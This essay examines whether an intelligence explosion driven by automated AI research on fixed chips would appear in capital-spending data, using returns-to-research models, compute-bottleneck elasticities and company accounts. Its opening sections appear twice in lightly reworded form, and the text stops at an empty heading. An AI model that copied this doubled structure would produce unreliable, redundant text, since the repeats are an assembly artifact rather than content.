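# Would a software-driven intelligence explosion show up in hardware and capital spending?

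## What is a software-driven intelligence explosion, and what does capital spending measure?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. It is a version of an idea from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea has become less remote since then because AI companies use AI systems in their own research, and they and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers. Some of that spending is public. Would people who track it notice if a software intelligence explosion began?

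### The feedback loop

AI developers make progress in two broad ways. They can use more compute, the computing work that AI chips supply, or they can improve the software, which includes the model's design, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts that surround a finished model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, explains how software improvement could feed on itself. People now pose most of the research questions, design the experiments and judge the results. If AI systems took over all of that work, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find further improvements in the software.

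Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, meaning that the same performance then needs half as much compute. In a simplified case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time, so the doubling time falls from six months to four and a half, then about three and a half, then about two and a half. If each doubling needs three times as much work, the doubling time rises to nine months and then to more than thirteen, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. Forethought thinks the historical evidence favors acceleration. This simplified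 case leaves out the compute that experiments need and the months that a training run can take. Forethought takes both obstacles seriously, and much of the dispute over whether the loop can run without more chips is about these two obstacles.

No company has closed the loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop" as the core business plan in the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public.

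Forethought's researchers distinguish three types of intelligence explosion, according to how much of the supply chain AI systems improve. A software intelligence explosion needs no hardware beyond the chips already in place. In a wider type, AI systems also design better chips. Factories must then make these chips, and AI companies must buy and install them, so manufacturing delays each round of improvement by some months. In the widest type, a full-stack explosion, AI systems and robots would expand the whole industrial chain by building more chip factories, more of the machines that equip them and more power stations to supply them, which would be slow at first and enormously expensive.

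These types would show up very differently in the accounts. A full-stack explosion would require a huge rise in physical investment, although much of it might come from chipmakers and power companies before chip buyers spent more. Better chip designs would lead to orders for new chips, but not necessarily larger budgets, since a company could get more compute for the same sum. A software intelligence explosion could happen without any orders for new chips.

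Forethought assumes a fixed stock of chips to isolate the software loop, not as a forecast. It expects hardware to keep growing once AI systems can automate AI research. A software-driven takeoff would therefore probably happen during a building boom, and heavy spending at the time would not be evidence against it. Forethought also warns that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power out of date for the leading developers. Most proposals for governing AI rely on such measures, which is one reason the question matters to governments as well as investors.

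### Spending is a flow, and chips are a stock

Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centers. It is a flow, measured in dollars per quarter. Installed chips are a stock, which grows as companies add chips and shrinks as they retire them. AI developers train models and run experiments on this stock, which includes chips bought last year but not those bought this quarter that aren't running yet.

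A rough formula helps to keep the pieces apart. Let *C* be the compute a developer has at its disposal, *s* the share of it that goes to AI development, and *A* its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields. The effective compute behind its progress is then

*E* = *s* × *A* × *C*.

A software intelligence explosion is runaway growth in *A*, whereas capital spending can raise *C*. A company can also raise *s* without buying more chips, by moving some from serving customers to research.

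The stock of AI chips is large, and most of it is new. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. (The H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023, is the usual unit for measuring AI computing capacity.) According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled during 2025, and companies installed 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. About two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was therefore less than a year old. Even if every buyer had stopped ordering chips on 1 January 2026, AI developers would still have had about three times as much compute as a year earlier.

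Only part of AI progress runs through *C*, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one breakdown. Compute in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Together they gave more than tenfold annual growth in effective training compute. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, added perhaps another factor of three, though this is an informal estimate by Anthropic. On these numbers, software contributed a factor of about nine a year and compute a factor of 4.5. The exact ratio is uncertain because the components are hard to measure separately, but even before any explosion, more than half of the measured progress came from software improvements that capital spending does not measure.

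## What is a software-driven intelligence explosion, and what does capital spending measure?

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. It is a version of an idea from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea has since become less remote because AI companies use AI systems in their own research, and they and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers. Some of that spending is publicly disclosed, which raises the question of whether people who track it would notice if such an explosion began.

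### The feedback loop

AI developers make progress in two broad ways. They can use more compute, which is the computing work that AI chips supply, or they can improve the software, which includes the model's design, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts used with a finished model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, explains how software improvement could lead to more software improvement. If AI systems took over all the work of AI research, from posing questions to designing experiments and testing the results, better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, who would improve the software further.

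Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, so that a given level of performance needs half as much compute after half a year. In a simplified case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time, so the doubling time falls from six months to four and a half, then about three and a half, then two and a half. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the next one takes nine months and the one after that more than thirteen, so progress slows down even though AI systems do all the research.

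Forethought thinks the historical evidence favors acceleration. The arithmetic leaves out two obstacles that Forethought takes seriously: experiments use up compute, and a training run can last months. The dispute over whether the loop can run without more chips is largely about these two obstacles.

No company has closed the loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work, but that it does not yet have a system that can develop its own successor unaided. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" as the core business plan in the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public.

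Forethought's researchers distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the supply chain AI systems improve. A software intelligence explosion needs no hardware beyond the chips already in place. In a wider type, AI systems also design better chips, so each round of improvement has to wait for factories to make the chips and AI companies to install them. The widest type, a full-stack explosion, covers the whole industrial chain, with AI systems and robots building more chip factories, chipmaking machines and power stations.

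These types would show up very differently in company accounts. A full-stack explosion would require a huge rise in physical investment, although much of it might come from chipmakers and power companies before chip buyers spent more. Better chip designs would lead to orders for new chips but not necessarily larger budgets, since a company could get more compute for the same money. A software intelligence explosion could happen without any new chip orders.

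Forethought assumes a fixed stock of chips to isolate the software loop, but it expects hardware to keep growing in practice. A software-driven takeoff would therefore probably happen during a building boom, and heavy spending at the time would not be evidence against it. Forethought also warns that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power out of date for the leading developers. Most proposals for governing AI rely on such measures, so the question matters to governments as well as investors.

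### Spending is a flow, and chips are a stock

Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centers. It is a flow, measured in dollars per quarter. Installed chips are a stock, which grows as companies add chips and shrinks as they retire them. Developers train models and run experiments on this stock, so they benefit from this quarter's purchases only once the new chips are running, and they can still use chips bought last year.

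A rough formula keeps the pieces apart. Let *C* be the compute a developer has at its disposal, *s* the share of it that goes to AI development, and *A* its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields. The effective compute behind its progress is then

*E* = *s* × *A* × *C*.

Capital spending raises *C*. A software intelligence explosion is runaway growth in *A*. A company can also raise *s* without buying more chips, by moving the ones it has from customers' work to research.

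The world's stock of AI chips is large and very new. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that drove the growth of 2023 and is now used as a unit of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025, and companies installed 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. About two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was therefore less than a year old. Even if every buyer had stopped ordering on January 1, 2026, developers would have started the year with about three times as much compute as a year earlier.

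*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one breakdown of how much AI progress comes through *C*. Compute in notable frontier training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, added perhaps another factor of three, though that figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic. On these numbers, software contributed a factor of about nine a year, and compute half that. The components are hard to measure separately, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but a large part of progress before any explosion came from software improvements that capital spending does not measure.

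Even the size of *C* depends on how it is measured. In its *Data Insights* series, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Counting dollars or chips would miss most of that difference.

### Where AI compute appears in company accounts

The simplest case is a company that buys its own chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports from Google's earnings call that the company spent $51.4 billion on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026, and that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. The rest went to data centers. Google generally depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years, so the full purchase counts as capital spending immediately but reduces profit gradually.

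Capital spending can include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, and Fitzgerald counts them in Amazon's total. Other obligations don't enter the quarterly figure until later. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will then pay rent on the buildings. Fitzgerald could not tell whether even that 20% would appear in Meta's reported capital spending.

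The companies most likely to be first to automate AI research rent most of their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They record their payments to cloud providers as operating expenses, while the chips appear as capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or a smaller cloud company. Adding these payments to the cloud companies' capital spending would count the same chips twice. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to press reports of its audited accounts relayed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion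 on compute*.

Anthropic's figures are public because the company had to file a prospectus before its November 2026 listing, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even with the filing, estimates of how much compute Anthropic has committed to buy differ. Forlini puts the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic is also changing how it obtains compute. Around the end of September, it began leasing capacity in data centers that partners will run for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Such a shift can move spending to a different line of the accounts, or to another company's books, without changing the number of chips in use.

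Ownership is therefore a poor guide to use. Epoch AI finds that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out, and they also use it for their own models, for search and for choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls the ranking of these uses by size quite unclear. The five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, if one adds up Epoch's median estimates:

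| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

That is around two fifths of the stock. It covers both research and inference, which is running trained models for customers and others. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so the compute used for research was much smaller still. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the chips stay in its fleet for years. It can change how it uses them from week to week while its suppliers' capital spending stays the same.

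### The present scale

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the largest "hyperscalers" (companies with huge fleets of data centers), spent over $210 billion on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, that was 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. The total includes spending on things other than AI chips. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

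Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports capital spending forecasts from the analyst firm TrendForce for a wider group of nine American and Chinese cloud providers. TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. The growth rate falls, but the yearly increase in dollars grows from about $490 billion to at least $540 billion, so an observer could call the forecast either a slowdown or a speed-up.

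Official statistics cover less. Construction spending on US data centers reached an annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year, but the Census Bureau's figure excludes the servers and racks inside the buildings (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). The United States is a reasonable place to look, since 72% of the world's AI compute has gone there since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

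For chips, the best public series is an estimate of the computing power sold each quarter. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in under five months. Computing power sold is also growing faster than the hyperscalers' spending, as expected when each generation of chips delivers more compute per dollar.

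### What it would take for a takeoff to show up

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, whatever the cause. Spending data would reveal one only if they departed from their trend, did so in time, and allowed someone to attribute the departure to automated AI research.

Growth would have to be very fast to stand out from a trend that is already so steep. Growth of 84% a year is about 16% a quarter, but growth in a single quarter can be far from that. Amazon's capital spending rose 44% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Over the same three months, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it ships for Google, mostly because it shipped more units and partly because the newer ones are more powerful. Neither increase needs an intelligence explosion to explain it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024,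 but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. A modest speed-up would be just as hard to establish.

One developer's extra demand could also be too small to detect in total capital spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026. If automated research led it to want 20% more, it would pay an extra $10 billion in rent. A year's rent covers only part of a chip's cost, so supplying that compute might require $30 billion of purchases. That is about 3% of TrendForce's $957 billion, well within the error of any forecast.

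Whether an indicator is timely depends on the speed of the takeoff. Forethought thinks that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months. In the accelerating example above, the first sixteenfold gain in software efficiency takes about sixteen months and the next takes about five. An indicator that lags by six months might still be useful during the first gain, but it would show the second only after it was over.

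Even a large, early jump in capital spending would be hard to attribute to automated research. A surge in chip purchases could come from customer demand, research agents, rivalry between companies or a new generation of chips, and the same chip can serve a paying customer in the morning and run experiments at night. Google divides its capital spending into equipment and buildings, which doesn't show how either is used. The most direct evidence about automated research comes from measures that don't appear in hyperscalers' capital budgets. In October 2026, for instance, Epoch AI estimated that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

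## Can AI progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips?

Automated researchers could keep speeding up software progress without new chips only under two conditions. Each software improvement must add more research capacity than the next one uses up, and the installed chips must be able to run the experiments that all those researchers need. Several groups have tried to estimate whether these conditions hold, and their results are consistent with either answer.

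### Returns to software research

The usual measure of the first condition is the return to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when an improvement in the researchers' quality or speed is equally valuable.

For software to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. In a fully automated lab with a fixed set of chips, the workforce also doubles each time, which halves the time the work takes. Therefore

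next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is exactly one, software doubles at a steady pace. Each doubling is quicker than the last if *r* is above one, and slower if it is below one. In the earlier examples, *r* is about 1.7 for the loop that speeds up and about 0.6 for the one that slows down.

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought shows how much depends on *r*. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The formula then implies infinitely many doublings in less than three months, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months on the same hardware.

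Researchers estimate *r* from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort, and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for improvements made after the main training run and for new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't capture, for a best guess of 1 to 4.

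They then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. The historical data come from years when compute grew very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more and bigger experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem with all existing estimates of *r*. Because compute and software improved together, it is hard to tell how much software would have improved without the extra compute.

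### How large the speed-up could be, and how long it could last

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the loop with compute held constant. Their starting point is AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much research labor. Three parameters drive the results:

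| Parameter | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 8-fold | 2- to 32-fold |
| Returns to software research (*r*) at the start | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 11 | 6 to 16 |

As software approaches its limits, *r* falls steadily to zero, so every simulated explosion eventually slows down.

Davidson and Houlden more than halve their estimate of *r* to account for fixed hardware. They begin with the 1.4 from computer vision, double it because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then lower it for fixed hardware, first to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5,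 leaving a median of 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI automates research. Most of these steps are judgments, and a somewhat more pessimistic view of any one of them would put the median below one.

Davidson and Houlden estimate, from many random draws of the parameters, a roughly 60% chance that the explosion produces more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it produces more than ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress in four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates from compute and software combined. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress in one year. They regard the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

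They don't give a single figure for the length of the fast phase, but it can be calculated by putting their median values into their formulas. Software, measured in units of research labor, had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about eleven days. Later doublings shorten only slightly, to just under ten days, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and labor is only one input to research. After about eight doublings, in a little under three months, *r* falls below one and the acceleration ends. Software progress remains faster than it was before automation for about a year and a half. The first twelve months bring about 26 doublings, or just over three years of AI progress at the recent rate.

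If the limits of software are twice as far away, the acceleration lasts nearly five months instead. In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, and the accelerating phase lasts about one financial quarter.

### The compute bottleneck

Davidson and Houlden treat research as the product of two inputs, cognitive labor and compute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Under this assumption, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Skeptics object that AI research is empirical. Better planning can make some experiments unnecessary, but researchers must still run the rest, and as the easy ideas run out, each further improvement takes more experiments.

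Economists would express the objection with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *K* be experimental compute, *L* research labor and *Y* the pace of software progress. With equal weights on the two inputs,

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Set *K* and *L* to one at the start, so that *Y* is also one. Now hold *K* fixed and let *L* grow without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term with *L* shrinks to nothing and *Y* approaches

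(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so research can go at most twice as fast, no matter how many automated researchers the lab runs or how clever they are. At 0.8 the exponent is 4 and the limit is 16 times as fast. The table also shows the formula's results for the 900-fold increase in labor that Davidson and Houlden start from, ignoring any duplication of work.

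| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 30 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.8, the pace of progress could jump eightfold at the moment of automation. After that, all further growth in research labor could at most double the pace again, while new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

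Writers at Epoch AI made this version of the objection. No one had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about fivefold. They argued that substitution this weak would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives several reasons to think that σ is higher in AI research. Economists usually estimate it from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands or more. Their estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize production around the more plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize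 a lab in days or weeks. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Davidson's most direct reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips doesn't. A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the compute available. Davidson argues that the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute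 over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but the number of researchers and the amount of compute both rose steeply over the same years, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor, such as running smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and optimizing every layer of the software, he doubts that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold and finds even 30-fold rather low. He therefore places σ between about 0.83 and 1. He adds that the objection succeeds only if a shortage of compute blocks every route to better AI, and some routes, such as improving the tools and prompts around a finished model, need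 few large experiments.

Davidson concludes that a bottleneck probably wouldn't matter much early on, though it could stop the explosion later. But in the formula, the choice between 0.83 and 1 already makes a threefold difference with 900 times the labor. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

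### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ in AI research itself. If σ is below one, fixed compute caps research effort. Growth can then explode only if better software makes further improvements so much easier to find that a constant team of human researchers would also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above one, there is no such cap, and whether growth explodes depends on the returns to research.

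Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over that decade compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that keeps its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher, and σ measures the size of that response. The two inputs are substitutes if compute per employee rises by more than 1% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and complements if it rises by less.

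Whitfill and Wu first use research compute itself as the input and estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the second version of the analysis, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

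Neither number deserves much confidence. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the first estimate drops to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but a value below one implies a ceiling, though a distant one of about 300-fold by the formula above. The second estimate has a deeper problem, because Whitfill and Wu lack data on research compute and assume that it always equals a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the result badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments.

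A better test would vary the inputs deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that depend on scale

Besides limiting experiments, fixed compute could hold back software because some algorithms may be worth having only in very large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that would explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

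They first took a small modern language model and removed recent improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Together these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Other innovations, which they assessed from published studies, reduced it by less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they trained models of different sizes to see whether any gains grew with scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, did grow with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

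Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both produce larger gains in larger training runs. The result depends on a very long extrapolation, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of what forecasters count as software progress depended on both a few ideas and a great deal of hardware.

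A lab that stopped adding chips today would keep the gains it already has, since its existing chips can train very large models, but it might miss the next gain of this kind if the algorithm becomes worthwhile only at a scale the lab can't reach. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so automated research on fixed hardware eventually stops making progress. More hopefully, they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for any other kind. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would search for methods that make better use of it, as academic labs already do to some extent. No one has yet tested how much they would find.

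### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute over production functions by asking how much each gain in AI capability speeds up research in practice. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. From past models, they estimate that one more point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies a return to research of one. Keeping the same pace of progress while efficiency rises by 15% therefore takes about 15% more research effort. If a one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive, it supplies the extra effort needed for the next point, and progress can accelerate with no growth in compute or human labor.

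The return so far appears to be about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering work at all. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, but meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it refers to people's own tasks, which are only part of what research requires.

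Their conclusion that AI has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration is more fragile than the comparison of 15% with 9% suggests. One estimate they collect is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of development. Using that figure and keeping their other assumptions would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster than the calibration assumes, each unit of effort produces less progress, which raises the threshold. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit of each new model was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

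A trial by the evaluation nonprofit METR gives one reason for caution. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people also compete. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than those from human labor.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two factors that a single *r* combines. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In Tadepalli's model, the slower of the two to improve limits the pace of progress. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI systems take on more tasks with the same chips, so each task gets less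 compute.

For an explosion, the returns for efficiency and capability must both exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, which gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return, estimated from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and the distribution of task lengths, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed one in 49% of simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the draws only span the range of published evidence.

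The firmer finding is that efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of draws. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. But the model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for their experiments. It therefore shows that the loop could stall even if experiments needed no compute, but not whether a shortage of experiments would stall it sooner.

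### What each answer implies for buying chips

If *r* is well above one and labor substitutes easily for compute, a lab could go from automating its research to building far more capable systems on the chips it already has. With equal weights on labor and compute and an elasticity of substitution of one, doubling experimental compute still speeds up research by about 40%. The lab would therefore have good reason to order more chips, but it could keep making progress before they arrived.

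If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is around 0.8, a takeoff could begin on installed chips and need new ones later. Research might speed up eightfold or more before the shortage of compute became severe. Once labor is practically unlimited, the pace of research is proportional to experimental compute, so doubling the pace again requires twice as many chips. Spending would have to rise for the acceleration to continue, but the rise could come after the most dramatic part of the speedup.

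If the elasticity is 0.5 or lower, or if only experiments near the size of the largest models count, automation would at best double the pace. Any further speedup would require more chips from the start, in proportion to the extra research, so a large takeoff would be impossible without large purchases. The bottleneck would also make each chip more valuable to the lab. Scale-dependent algorithms would require more chips too, for bigger training clusters as well as more experiments. If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the weak side, a lab could make up for a shortfall by buying chips to run more automated researchers.

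Even with slow returns, a burst of progress could happen on existing chips. With *r* at 0.7 and no severe bottleneck, the thirtyfold improvement in Eth and Davidson's example takes ten months and requires no new chips. To keep up that pace afterward, a lab would have to add compute.

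## Would automated AI researchers make each chip worth more?

With automated research, a chip that now answers customers' questions could do the work of a researcher, and AI companies pay researchers very well. If labs bid for chips according to what that work is worth, chip spending should jump once AI systems can do it.

### The break-even rent of a chip

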